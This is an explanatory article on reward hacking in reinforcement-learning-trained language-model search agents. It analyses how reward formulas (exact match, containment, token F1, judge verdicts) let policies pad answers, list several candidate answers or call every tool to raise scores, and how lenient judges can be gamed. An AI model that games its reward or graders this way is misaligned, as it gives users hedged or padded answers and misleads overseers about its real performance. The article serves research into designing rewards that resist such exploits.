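# Reward hacking in language-model search agents trained by reinforcement learning

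## How search agents are trained and what their rewards measure

A search agent is a language model that answers a question after one or more rounds of writing search queries and reading the results. Commercial "deep research" products work roughly this way, as do many small open models that research groups have published since early 2025. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward measures the quality of the research only roughly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get a high score without doing good research, for instance by listing every plausible name or by answering from memory when it should have searched.

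Retrieval-augmented generation, the older way to connect a language model to a search engine, retrieves once and generates once. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, contrast this with agents that decide when to search, what to ask and how to use the results. Some of these agents return a short answer, such as a name or a date, and others return a report of several pages. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, note that evaluators grade short answers largely by matching them against a reference, and reports by factuality, citations, structure and coverage. Training rewards for the two kinds of output differ in much the same way.

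### One rollout

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set out a training recipe that many later projects copied or varied. Each rollout, or complete attempt at a question, starts from a short prompt with instructions to reason first, search if knowledge is missing, and give the final answer without detailed explanation. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes until it closes either a search tag or an answer tag. After a search tag, the program extracts the query, runs it against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the transcript, and the policy continues writing from there. An answer tag ends the rollout. If the policy produces neither tag, the program inserts an instruction to rethink. Each rollout is limited to four actions.

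In one rollout published by Jin and colleagues, a trained search agent was asked for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The agent searched for the perfume and found Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi, then ran a third search on where McComb is, and answered "McComb, Mississippi". That matched the gold answer, the reference stored with the question, so the reward was 1. A model they trained without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, but it could just as well have been unnecessary. The reward is the same either way because it is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer.

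The update also leaves out the retrieved passages. Because the policy did not write them, Jin and colleagues mask them in the transcript and compute the update only over the policy's own tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on exact match over seven question sets with masking, compared with 0.343 without it and 0.304 for plain retrieval-augmented generation.

### From rewards to updates

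Jin and colleagues used PPO by default, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. They also tried group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which needs no second network. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, trained its agent with GRPO and without any worked examples of reasoning. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other. For rollout *i* with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

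$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty term usually discourages drift from the starting model.

Search-R1's GRPO runs use groups of five rollouts. If one rollout is correct and scores 1 while the other four are wrong and score 0, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If four are correct and one is wrong, each correct rollout gets only +0.5. For rewards with two values, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a correct rollout's advantage as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, so the advantage is larger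 when correct rollouts are rarer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can reinforce a wrong answer as strongly as a correct one. Suppose all five answers are wrong, but the reward gives partial credit and one of them scores 0.1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so that answer's advantage is +2, the same as a lone correct answer's. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, list this normalisation among GRPO's known biases, though Dr. GRPO, a variant without it, brought no clear gain in their own agent.

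If all five rollouts score the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions zero-variance prompts. They are common. In the agent that *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, about 40% of the rollouts in a training batch had zero advantage, and because the loss averages over the whole batch, they also diluted the signal from the others. Cutting the share to about 28% made the measured gradient 1.16 times as large. Wan and colleagues addressed the same problem by filtering the training questions. They had the starting model attempt each question 256 times and kept only those it answered correctly some of the time, between 2.5% and 10% for their harder source.

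When a question is too hard for the policy, every honest rollout scores zero. If even one rollout in the group scores above zero through a reward hack, that hack is the only behaviour the update can reinforce.

Credit within a rollout is just as coarse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of GRPO that gives the same advantage to every token the policy wrote in a rollout. Under GRPO, the third search in the perfume rollout would therefore get as much reinforcement as the two that found the answer.

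### Rewards that compare the answer with a gold answer

Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the agent's answer equals the gold answer after normalisation, such as lowercasing and removing punctuation, and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines EM as a match with any one of a set of accepted answers. Cover exact match (CEM) gives 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the agent's answer.

Two further rewards count words. Token recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer. Token precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the gold answer, and token F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, write F1 in its handiest form:

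$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

Here *PN* is the number of words in the policy's answer, *RN* the number in the gold answer and *IN* the number they share.

A judge model is a second language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the policy's answer and returns a verdict. For evaluation, Song and colleagues prompted the judge to return True if the policy's answer fully agrees with the gold answer in meaning and key information, and False otherwise.

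An invented example shows how much these measures differ. The question is "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Calder?" and the gold answer is "Elena Marsh". One rollout answers "Elena Marsh". A second answers in 18 words, "Surviving harbour records show that Scottish engineer Elena Marsh designed Port Calder lighthouse and supervised construction until 1887". A third answers "Elena Ward", who is a different person.

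| Reward | Correct name | Correct name in an 18-word sentence | Wrong name, "Elena Ward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CEM | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token F1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Judge's verdict (expected) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

EM marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the gold answer. CEM and token recall don't penalize length, and a longer answer has more chances to contain the right words. Token F1 does penalize length, but in this example it scores the wrong engineer higher than the right one in a full sentence, because the wrong name shares "Elena", which is half of the gold answer. A wrong name with no word in common, such as "Thomas Ward", would score 0 on every row. Wan and colleagues also argue that EM is too strict and that F1 can reward factually wrong answers with overlapping words.

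Studies disagree on which string match trains the best agent. Song and colleagues trained the same model with each of the three and scored the results by CEM on three question sets. The averages were 39.7 for EM training, 59.5 for CEM and 60.6 for F1. But the EM-trained model trailed the F1-trained one by only 3.4 points on HotpotQA and by 34.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the larger gap may be due more to one bad run than to exact match. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with its EM-trained model beating its F1-trained model even when both were scored by F1. The two studies used different training algorithms, among other differences.

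When Wan and colleagues replaced the F1 reward with the verdict of a cheap judge model, their agent improved substantially. The cheap judge agreed with a more expensive one in 97.62% of cases, but both had a short gold answer to check against, which makes judging easy. *SearchGym* (2026) still trains on token F1, a string-matching reward, and uses the judge for evaluation.

### Rewards for reports, and supplements

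A long report has no gold answer to match. A rubric reward replaces it with a list of criteria, each of which a judge model checks separately. In the simplest version the reward is the weighted share that the report meets:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the judge's score on criterion *k*, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. For the lighthouse, one criterion might be that the report names the designer and another that it explains how anyone knows. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains long-form research agents on rubrics that evolve over training.

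A citation reward gives credit for claims whose cited sources exist and support them. The prompt in *DR Tulu* requires the agent to wrap each factual claim in a tag listing the identifiers of the search snippets it is based on, and forbids invented identifiers. A simple look-up can then confirm that a source exists, but whether the snippet supports the claim is a matter of judgement, which is usually left to another judge model.

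Most recipes add smaller terms to the main reward. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives a well-formed rollout its token F1 as a reward and a malformed one −1. Song and colleagues begin with a stage in which the reward doesn't depend on the answer, with 0.5 given for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format. A later stage drops the search reward and adds F1. An unconditional reward for searching encourages pointless searches, so *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies its search bonus by the answer's score, and a rollout whose answer scores zero gets no bonus. A judge assigns that score on a scale of fixed levels.

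### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition uses two reward functions: the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and the proxy, which the training algorithm optimises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is almost impossible to meet, because over the set of all stochastic policies it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant.

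*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if optimising it breaks this correlation and produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

Researchers who study search agents use "reward hacking" more loosely than *Correlated Proxies* does, to mean getting a high reward through behaviour the reward's designers did not want. An agent that pads its answers may still get more questions right than the untrained model did, and its padding would then not be reward hacking under the paper's stricter definition. The looser definition fits the literature better because developers usually notice the unwanted behaviour first and seldom have a true reward to compare against.

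Training can also fail without any exploit. Deng and colleagues traced how Search-R1's GRPO runs collapsed after improving quickly. Wrong rollouts often began with a good search, and by step 140 of one run, around 60% of them opened with a query that fetched the same documents as a correct rollout's query. Because GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, the update made those good queries less likely along with the bad answers. The probability of correct rollouts began to fall at about step 60, while the reward was still rising. After about step 120 the gradients exploded, and the model eventually produced random tokens. Adding a penalty on falling probabilities, without changing the reward, stabilised training and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's results by 37.1% over plain GRPO.

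*CodeScout* (2026), an agent that searches code repositories, failed more simply. It kept using up its steps without submitting an answer, and its reward fell to nearly zero. The training-reward curve is a decent first test for distinguishing an exploit from a collapse. During an exploit, reward stays steady or rises while an independent measure of quality falls, whereas in a collapse both fall. By that test, the nonsensical late-training output that Song and colleagues list alongside their reward-hacking problems looks more like instability, unless that output earned high reward.

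Benchmark scores can also be inflated without reward hacking. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied trained agents that find a test's own questions and answers on the open web. Answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical test, could be found this way, and contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on one benchmark's biology and chemistry questions. This makes the evaluation misleading, but the agent isn't learning from a reward, since its weights do not change during a test. If the same leaks appeared during training and the agent learned to search for them, that would be reward hacking.

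### Mention, measurement, ablation

Reports of exploits vary widely in strength, and the weakest are brief mentions. *ZeroSearch* (2025) states in one sentence that, in preliminary experiments, an exact-match reward led the policy to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. EM as defined above gives 0 to an answer with even one extra word, so the reward was probably closer to CEM. *LeTS* (2025) states that exact match is known to induce reward hacking, but it cites Song and colleagues, who observed overlong answers under CEM. Mentions are still useful because they come from people who watched the runs, but they rarely give enough detail to check the reward or the size of the effect.

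*MaskSearch* (2025) measured the effect of the reward by training with three different ones and comparing the results under a judge model. The policy trained on token recall padded its answers with irrelevant material. Training on a judge's verdict brought improvements of 34.71 and 19.48 over the other two rewards. Swapping one reward for another changes several things at once, so such a comparison shows more clearly that a reward failed than which part of it caused the failure.

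In an ablation, researchers remove a single safeguard, retrain the agent and look for the exploit. The clearest example comes from chemistry rather than search. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trains an agent to call the right chemistry software tools, with a reward that normally balances recall against precision. When the reward measured only recall, the agent learned to call every tool. Restoring the precision term raised the tool-selection F1 from 32.82 to 95.38 and brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of the correct count. These runs deliberately skipped the usual warm-up on example rollouts so that it would not dampen the exploit. They show that a recall-only reward permits this behaviour. A warmed-up agent might well learn it less often, but these runs don't measure that.

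## Padding the answer and listing several candidates

The recall-only chemistry agent called every tool because its reward had no penalty for wrong calls. Similarly, if a search agent's reward depends only on whether its response contains the gold answer, the policy can gain by adding text until the response probably contains it. Researchers have seen policies add irrelevant material, which this section calls padding, and list several rival candidates. In both cases, the reader still has to work out which part is the answer.

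### When a second candidate pays

Whether a list gets a higher reward than a single answer depends on the reward formula and on how certain the agent is. Suppose the agent in the lighthouse example has finished searching and, based on the evidence, Elena Marsh has a 0.4 probability of being the correct answer and Thomas Ward has a 0.3 probability. The agent can answer with one name or with both.

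Under EM, the list "Elena Marsh, Thomas Ward" always earns no reward because it matches neither possible gold answer. Under token recall or CEM, it earns the full reward if either name is right, so its expected reward is 0.7, compared with 0.4 for Marsh alone.

Token F1 falls in between. Suppose an answer lists *k* candidates, each *L* words long and with no words in common, and one of them is the gold answer. The answer then has *kL* words, the gold answer has *L*, and they share *L*:

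$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{kL + L} = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

The right name alone scores 1, a list of two scores 2/3 and a list of three scores 1/2. If the two likeliest candidates have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, naming both beats naming one when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1 + p_2) > p_1, \quad \text{which means} \quad p_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}p_1$$

Ward's probability of 0.3 is more than half of Marsh's 0.4, so listing both names gives a higher expected reward than answering with Marsh alone. The table shows the expected rewards and includes a third candidate with a probability of 0.2.

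| Reward | Marsh only | Marsh and Ward | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| CEM or token recall | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge that accepts any list containing the gold answer | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge that rejects lists | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Under F1, adding the third name lowers the expected reward. By the same algebra, adding a candidate raises the expected reward only if its probability is more than half the expected F1 of the list so far. The third name's probability is 0.2, which is less than half of the 0.47 expected from the first two. No list of this kind can have twice the expected F1 of the best single guess, whereas under recall a list of ten equally likely candidates has ten times the expected reward of a single guess.

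Under F1, small changes in wording can determine whether listing two candidates scores better than naming one. Suppose Elena Marsh is right with probability 0.4 and Thomas Ward with probability 0.3. Normalisation removes commas, but "or" counts as a word, so "Elena Marsh or Thomas Ward" scores only 4/7 when one of the names is right. Its expected F1 is exactly 0.4, the same as for Marsh alone. If the rival is instead Elena Ward, the shared first name gives "Elena Marsh" a score of 0.5 when Ward is right, for an average of 0.55, while listing both full names averages 0.47. The highest-scoring answer would be "Elena Marsh Ward", which averages 0.56 even though no such person exists.

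GRPO complicates this because its normalisation largely ignores the size of reward differences. Suppose four of five rollouts name Marsh and the fifth lists both names. If Marsh is right, the four score 1 and the list scores 0.67, which gives the list an advantage of −2. If Ward is right, only the list scores, and its advantage is +2. Marsh is right more often, so on balance the updates discourage the list even though it has the higher expected F1. But if two rollouts name Marsh, two name Ward and one lists both, the list's advantage is about +0.3 whichever name is right. F1 therefore encourages listing mainly on questions where the policy's answers vary between rollouts. Under recall or CEM, the list can't score below a single name from the same pair, so its advantage is never negative in either group.

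### Padding under a recall reward, enumeration under a length penalty

*MaskSearch*, published by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab in May 2025, describes a policy that switched from padding to listing when the reward changed. The project first trains agents to fill in masked names, dates and terms in Wikipedia passages using search, and then to answer HotpotQA questions. To choose a reward, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of three answer rewards and tracked its response length, token recall and a judge's score on a development set. Half of the total reward was for the answer and half was for correct format.

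When the reward was plain token recall, the policy padded its answers, which made its responses much longer. This is expected, because an extra word can raise recall but never lower it.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length. With |*a*| for the length of the policy's answer, |*g*| for the length of the gold answer and *TR* for token recall, the reward became

$$R = TR - 0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|a|}{8\,|g|},\, 0\right),\, 4\right)$$

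The logarithm is zero or negative until the answer is more than eight times as long as the gold answer, so there is no penalty up to that length. Each doubling after that adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8 at 128 times the gold length. If the program counts words and the gold answer is a two-word name, the policy can list eight such names without a penalty. Even an answer of 256 words or more earns 0.2 if it contains the gold answer, while a short wrong answer that shares no words with the gold answer earns 0.

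This penalty shortened the answers substantially, but the policy then listed several candidate answers within the length that went unpenalized. *MaskSearch* reports this without examples or a count, so it is unclear how often it happened. The behavior is unsurprising given the formula, because each plausible name has a real chance of being the gold answer, which makes names a better use of limited space than irrelevant sentences.

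A stricter penalty of the same form would not necessarily have helped. Suppose the penalty began when an answer exceeded the length of the gold answer, rather than eight times that length. Listing Marsh and Ward would then incur a penalty of 0.2, leaving an expected reward of 0.5, still more than the 0.4 for Marsh alone. To give the list a lower expected reward than Marsh alone, the penalty for adding Ward would have to exceed 0.3, the probability that Ward is right. A penalty that high would also apply to correct answers that use twice as many words as the gold answer.

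The third reward was a verdict of 0 or 1 from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the policy's answer with the gold answer. It beat the other two rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 points, and the researchers adopted it. They don't name the metric behind these figures, but it is probably the judge's score on the development set, and the judge there was also a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A policy trained on a judge's verdicts has an advantage when the same model, or a closely related one, grades the test. That probably inflates the gaps somewhat, though it is unlikely to explain all of a 35-point difference.

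The main benchmark tables in *MaskSearch*, however, report token recall, the measure that the first policy had learned to inflate. Readers therefore can't tell from these tables whether one of the compared agents padded its answers more than another.

### Two rewards called exact match

Other projects dropped a string-matching reward for similar reasons, but they disagree about which string-matching reward caused the problem. *ZeroSearch* trains a search agent with a language model in place of a search engine, which avoids paying for hundreds of thousands of real queries. It switched to token F1 after preliminary runs with a reward it calls exact match produced overlong answers.

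The discarded reward probably checked whether the response contained the correct answer, as CEM does, since strict EM gives no credit to a response with extra words. This is a guess, because *ZeroSearch* defines exact match strictly for its evaluation but gives no formula for the discarded training reward.

It is also unclear how much the switch to F1 helped. *ZeroSearch* gives no answer lengths or scores with its remark about the early runs. Its main experiments use F1 for every agent trained by reinforcement learning, including its version of Search-R1. That makes the comparison between agents fair, but it leaves no exact-match run to compare with.

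*LeTS* also uses F1 rather than exact match in its reward, which is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the F1 for a well-formed rollout and 0 for a malformed one. But it still uses exact match to adjust the credit for individual search steps. The adjustment compares weak rollouts with strong ones, and a rollout counts as strong only if its answer matches the gold answer exactly. This is a sensible use of exact match, because a padded answer can never qualify.

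Song and colleagues, whose runs *LeTS* cites against exact match (EM), found that training with CEM often led to overlong answers. Training with EM gave the shortest responses of the three rewards they compared.

Their test scores give a rough measure of how much padding remained at the end of training. An answer that contains the gold answer plus other words passes CEM but fails EM, so the difference between a model's CEM and EM scores is the share of its answers with such extra words.

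| Trained on | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 62.0 − 55.0 = 7.0 | 29.0 − 29.0 = 0 | 28.0 − 24.8 = 3.2 |
| CEM | 65.0 − 53.4 = 11.6 | 59.2 − 51.8 = 7.4 | 54.4 − 46.4 = 8.0 |
| Token F1 | 65.4 − 58.0 = 7.4 | 63.6 − 55.4 = 8.2 | 52.8 − 45.6 = 7.2 |

The CEM-trained model gave clearly more of these answers than the F1-trained one on HotpotQA, slightly more on Bamboogle and slightly fewer on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of its correct answers were not padded. On HotpotQA, exact matches made up 53.4 of its 65.0 points.

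That is much less padding than "often" suggests, and the format rules may be the reason. Song and colleagues allowed only a short final answer inside the answer tag and subtracted 2 from the reward when the format was wrong. They tightened these rules as they found exploits. The CEM model in their comparison may therefore have trained under rules that already discouraged padding, in which case the table understates how much padding CEM alone would produce.

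The F1 reward led to longer responses than CEM did in the training logs, but the final answers were not necessarily longer. The logged length probably also includes the reasoning and the queries, so a policy that searches more and reasons for longer can produce a long response with a short answer.

Song and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a miss with EM and CEM, but with F1 they used the score itself, which ranges from 0 to 1. The runs therefore differed in reward range and partial credit, as well as in how they treated extra words.

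Most of the disagreement comes from using one name for both strict matching and containment. Containment and recall are easy to game by writing more. F1 penalizes extra words, but adding a second candidate can sometimes still raise the expected reward, and models trained on F1 give slightly longer answers than those trained on EM. Strict EM is the hardest of these to exploit through length, but it isn't necessarily the best reward to train on, because its strictness about wording leaves more groups of rollouts without any training signal.

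### Judges that reject lists

A judge model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but its instructions determine whether it stops a policy from listing candidates. A judge that accepts any list containing the gold answer gives the policy the same incentive as recall does. In the lighthouse example, both give 0.7 for listing two names.

The training judge's prompt in *MaskSearch* includes "lists multiple answers" among the reasons to mark a response incorrect. In one of its examples, a response to a question about Barack Obama's children names Malia and Sasha but adds Susan and Einstein, and is marked incorrect. A response can express doubt as long as it commits to one answer. For example, the prompt marks as correct a response saying that most people would name Malia and Sasha but that this needs confirming.

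This rule may explain much of the judge's success against enumeration. The researchers replaced string matching with a judge and introduced the single-answer rule at the same time, and they report no run using the judge without the rule. Their result is therefore good evidence for that judge and prompt, but weaker evidence for judges in general.

Other judge prompts don't specify how to grade an answer that lists several candidates. The evaluation prompt that Song and colleagues used requires full agreement with the gold answer, so a strict judge would fail a list of two names, but a lenient one might pass it. *MaskSearch* also uses a second, much shorter judge prompt to select rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. Under that prompt, the judge only has to decide whether the response is correct given the gold answer. A rollout that listed several candidates could have passed this filter and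 been included in the training data.

Even a judge that usually rejects lists may not reject them often enough to discourage listing, especially on hard questions. Suppose the judge accepts a list containing the gold answer with probability *q*. Listing Marsh and Ward then earns 0.7*q* on average, which beats the 0.4 from a single guess only if the judge is lenient, with *q* above about 0.57. But on a hard question the agent may have ten equally likely candidates, and listing all ten beats a single guess whenever *q* is above 0.1.

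There appears to be no documented training run in which a search agent learned to list candidates to win credit from a judge, although a passing remark in a long technical paper would be easy to miss. The nearest case is the enumeration in *MaskSearch*, which occurred under a string-matching reward. The incentive exists in principle wherever the judge's prompt doesn't mention lists, and judges have proved easy to fool with cruder tricks, such as empty phrases. A single-answer rule adds only one sentence to the prompt, so there is little reason to wait for a documented case before including it.

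The rule does have a cost for questions with more than one right answer, because it penalises an agent for reporting what it found.

### Questions with several correct answers

Questions with more than one valid answer are common in the standard training sets. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they make up 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. One question from another set asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died. The gold answer is Constantinople, and he died there in the Çırağan Palace. An agent that answers "Çırağan Palace" gets no reward under EM or F1, though its answer is correct and more precise.

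To find the missing answers, Zhang and colleagues had five trained search agents attempt 49,938 questions 16 times each. They discarded answers that meant the same as the gold answer, and they discarded all of an agent's answers to a question if none of its 16 attempts found the gold answer. They kept a remaining answer if at least three of four commercial language models agreed that the retrieved passages supported it. Two co-authors examined a random sample of 100 of the kept answers and judged 96 valid. About 19% of the questions gained at least one alternative answer.

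The agent that they trained on these questions may give several answers, and its reward treats each one as a unit. If the agent gives *preds* answers and the question has *refs* accepted ones, of which the agent's answers match *hits*, then the answer-level F1 is

$$\text{AnsF1} = \frac{2 \times hits}{preds + refs}$$

When a question has only one accepted answer, this score is again 2/(*k* + 1) for a list of *k* candidates. Unlike token F1, the score doesn't depend on how long each candidate is or whether candidates share words. Listing synonyms doesn't help, since two names for the same accepted answer count as two predictions but only one match.

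Zhang and colleagues didn't use this score directly as the reward. A malformed rollout gets 0, a well-formed one without a hit gets 0.1, and a rollout with at least one hit gets

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,(1 - \text{AnsF1})$$

where α sets how much an imperfect list costs. A small α means that any hit earns nearly the full reward. They trained the 7-billion-parameter agent with three values of α and counted its answers over the course of training, which makes this one of the few direct measurements of how a reward setting affects listing.

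| α | Reward for one right and one wrong answer | Reward for one right and nine wrong | Second candidate pays if its probability relative to the first exceeds | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 8% | To list many answers, with the number rising quickly |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 17% | To give a moderate, stable number |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 42% | To give almost always one |

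The rewards and thresholds in the table follow from the formula for a question with one accepted answer. With α at 0.2, nine wrong answers reduced the reward by only 0.16, and the policy soon learned to list many candidates. The three runs differ only in α, so they are stronger evidence that the reward causes this behaviour than a comparison between two different rewards would be. At α = 0.8 the policy listed fewer candidates than expected from the thresholds, since adding a second candidate half as likely as the first should still have raised the expected reward. The normalisation in GRPO may be part of the reason, because it penalises a list heavily when the other rollouts in the group all give the right answer.

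Zhang and colleagues chose an α of 0.4 and conclude that the resulting agent gives several answers when a question calls for them and one otherwise. Their figures leave some doubt about this. The 7-billion-parameter agent gave more than one answer to 47.1% of MuSiQue's test questions, but by their estimate only 19.7% of those questions have a valid alternative. For HotpotQA the figures are 27.8% and 11.1%, and for TriviaQA 15.4% and 7.0%. Across the seven benchmarks with both figures, the agent gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as their estimate of ambiguity would justify. They call that estimate coarse, and it probably misses some valid alternatives. Still, with α at 0.4, a second guess raises the expected reward even when it is much less likely to be right than the first, so some of these lists may well be hedging.

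The same doubt applies to the test scores. The agent averaged 48.4 on answer-level F1 over four multi-step benchmarks, while an agent trained on the same questions with only the original gold answers averaged 44.4. But these benchmarks accept only one answer per question, and a well-chosen second guess raises the average score on them whether or not the question is ambiguous. AmbigQA is a better test because people wrote its alternative answers and its questions have 2.1 accepted answers on average. The agent scored 48.1 on AmbigQA and the single-answer agent scored 44.6, so the agent's lead was nearly as large on a benchmark where several answers can be correct.

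Some questions have dozens of correct answers, and agents usually fail on them by giving too few. Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SPADER*, trained agents on datasets such as QAMPARI, where each question has at least five answers and 13 on average. Agents tend to find the best-known answers in their first search and then stop. An F1 reward gives obscure and famous answers equal credit, so it offers no extra incentive to keep looking for the obscure ones.

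Shi and colleagues added a reward for each search. After every query, a program looks for correct answers in the retrieved text that the rollout hasn't come across before. Each new one earns

$$1 + \frac{4}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of rollouts in the group that found it. With 16 rollouts per question, an answer that all of them find earns 1.25 and an answer that only one finds earns 5. The program subtracts 0.01 for each search call and divides the result by the number of correct answers to the question. The final list then earns its own F1 score, or −1 if the format is wrong.

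The method rewards searching separately from answering. The search reward depends on what the search engine returns, so the policy can't earn it by adding a guess to its final list. Because the method computes a separate advantage for each step, the final answer gets credit only for its own F1.

In one published example, the question is which municipalities are in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, and there are 75 correct answers. An untrained agent searched once and named seven places, for an F1 of 0.05. The trained agent searched in three rounds, first for the county's municipalities in general and then by type, and named 42 places, for an F1 of 0.24. Only a third of the 42 counted as correct, partly because the scoring used exact matching. For instance, the agent wrote "Wilkes-Barre" where the reference list has "Wilkes-Barre city".

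A list of 42 with 28 misses is an improvement here, though on a question with one answer it would look like a clear case of reward hacking. F1 can still reward guessing. As in the lighthouse example, an extra entry raises the expected score if its probability of being right is more than half the list's current F1, so a lower F1 makes less likely guesses worth adding. For the list of 42, adding any place with a better than 12% chance of counting as correct would raise the expected score.

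The average results suggest that the agent's gains came mainly from better searching. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, it reached an F1 of 0.343 on QAMPARI, compared with 0.226 for plain GRPO and 0.317 for StepSearch, the strongest alternative that Shi and colleagues tested. Recall rose from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.312. Precision also rose, from 0.423 to 0.474, whereas guessing should have lowered it. When Shi and colleagues retrained the agent without the bonus for rare answers, its precision dropped to 0.309 and its F1 to 0.239.

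## Withholding the answer and stacking reasoning tags

Training on token F1 can also produce an agent that gives no answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues observed this in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, the February 2026 study in which EM training beat F1 training. They rebuilt the Search-R1 pipeline and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, varying the prompt, the reward and the training algorithm one at a time. Their reward experiments ran PPO for 600 steps on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. They tested the agents on those two question sets and five others.

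### Rollouts without an answer

When F1 was the only reward, the training score dropped sharply. Xu and colleagues found that the share of rollouts containing an answer fell along with the score, while the answers given stayed about as accurate as before. They call this pattern answer avoidance and saw it in both model sizes. For example, if 45% of an agent's answers are correct and it goes from always answering to answering 40% of the time, its overall accuracy falls from 45% to 18%.

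The policy probably stopped answering both easy and hard questions, because its accuracy on the questions it still answered held steady. If it had withheld answers only when it was uncertain, the remaining questions would have been easier, and its accuracy on them should have risen.

### Is this reward hacking?

Xu and colleagues attribute the withheld answers to the reward, which is zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one. In their view, the policy therefore learns the simpler behavior of not answering instead of complex reasoning.

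Withholding an answer never earns more reward than attempting one, which counts against this explanation. F1 can't go below zero, and the reward doesn't penalize effort or mistakes. If the agent in the lighthouse example is 40% sure the answer is Elena Marsh, naming her earns 0.4 on average and saying nothing earns 0. A policy that stops answering gets the lowest reward available, so it isn't reward hacking even in the loose sense. The training curve also suggests a collapse rather than reward hacking, because reward and accuracy fell together.

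The tie at zero also cannot be the whole cause. EM gives zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one, yet the EM run with the same prompt and algorithm stayed stable. If anything, F1 gives a stronger incentive to answer, because a wrong name like "Elena Ward" still earns partial credit.

Other agents trained on outcome rewards became more likely to answer. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), which trained the searching part of a multi-agent system this way, the share of runs with a final answer rose from 64.8% at step 100 to 99.3% by step 400. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the ReSearch agent trained from it on a correctness reward. When prompted to admit if they couldn't solve a question, the original model said "I don't know" 18.75% of the time and the trained agent 3.65%, though saying this isn't quite the same as stopping without an answer.

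More likely, something else destabilised the policy and the reward did too little to correct it. On a question the policy always gets wrong, a rollout with no answer and one with a wrong answer both score zero, so the reward doesn't favour answering. On a question it sometimes gets right, a rollout with no answer scores below average, so the update discourages withholding. Giving missing and wrong answers the same score therefore weakens the correction but doesn't train the policy to withhold answers.

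Research on mathematics agents suggests where such a push could come from. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (*SimpleTIR*, 2025) trained agents that write and run code over several turns. The code's output often differs from the text the model was trained on, and after reading it the model starts to choose tokens to which it would normally give a very low probability. Those tokens become part of its input for the next turn, which makes the problem worse. Eventually the model produces a turn with neither code nor an answer, often because it stops generating text too early.

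Xue and colleagues dropped every rollout containing an empty turn from the update, which stabilised training. This is good evidence that the empty turns were a symptom of drift, because the method never penalises them. Search results may have a milder effect because they are ordinary prose.

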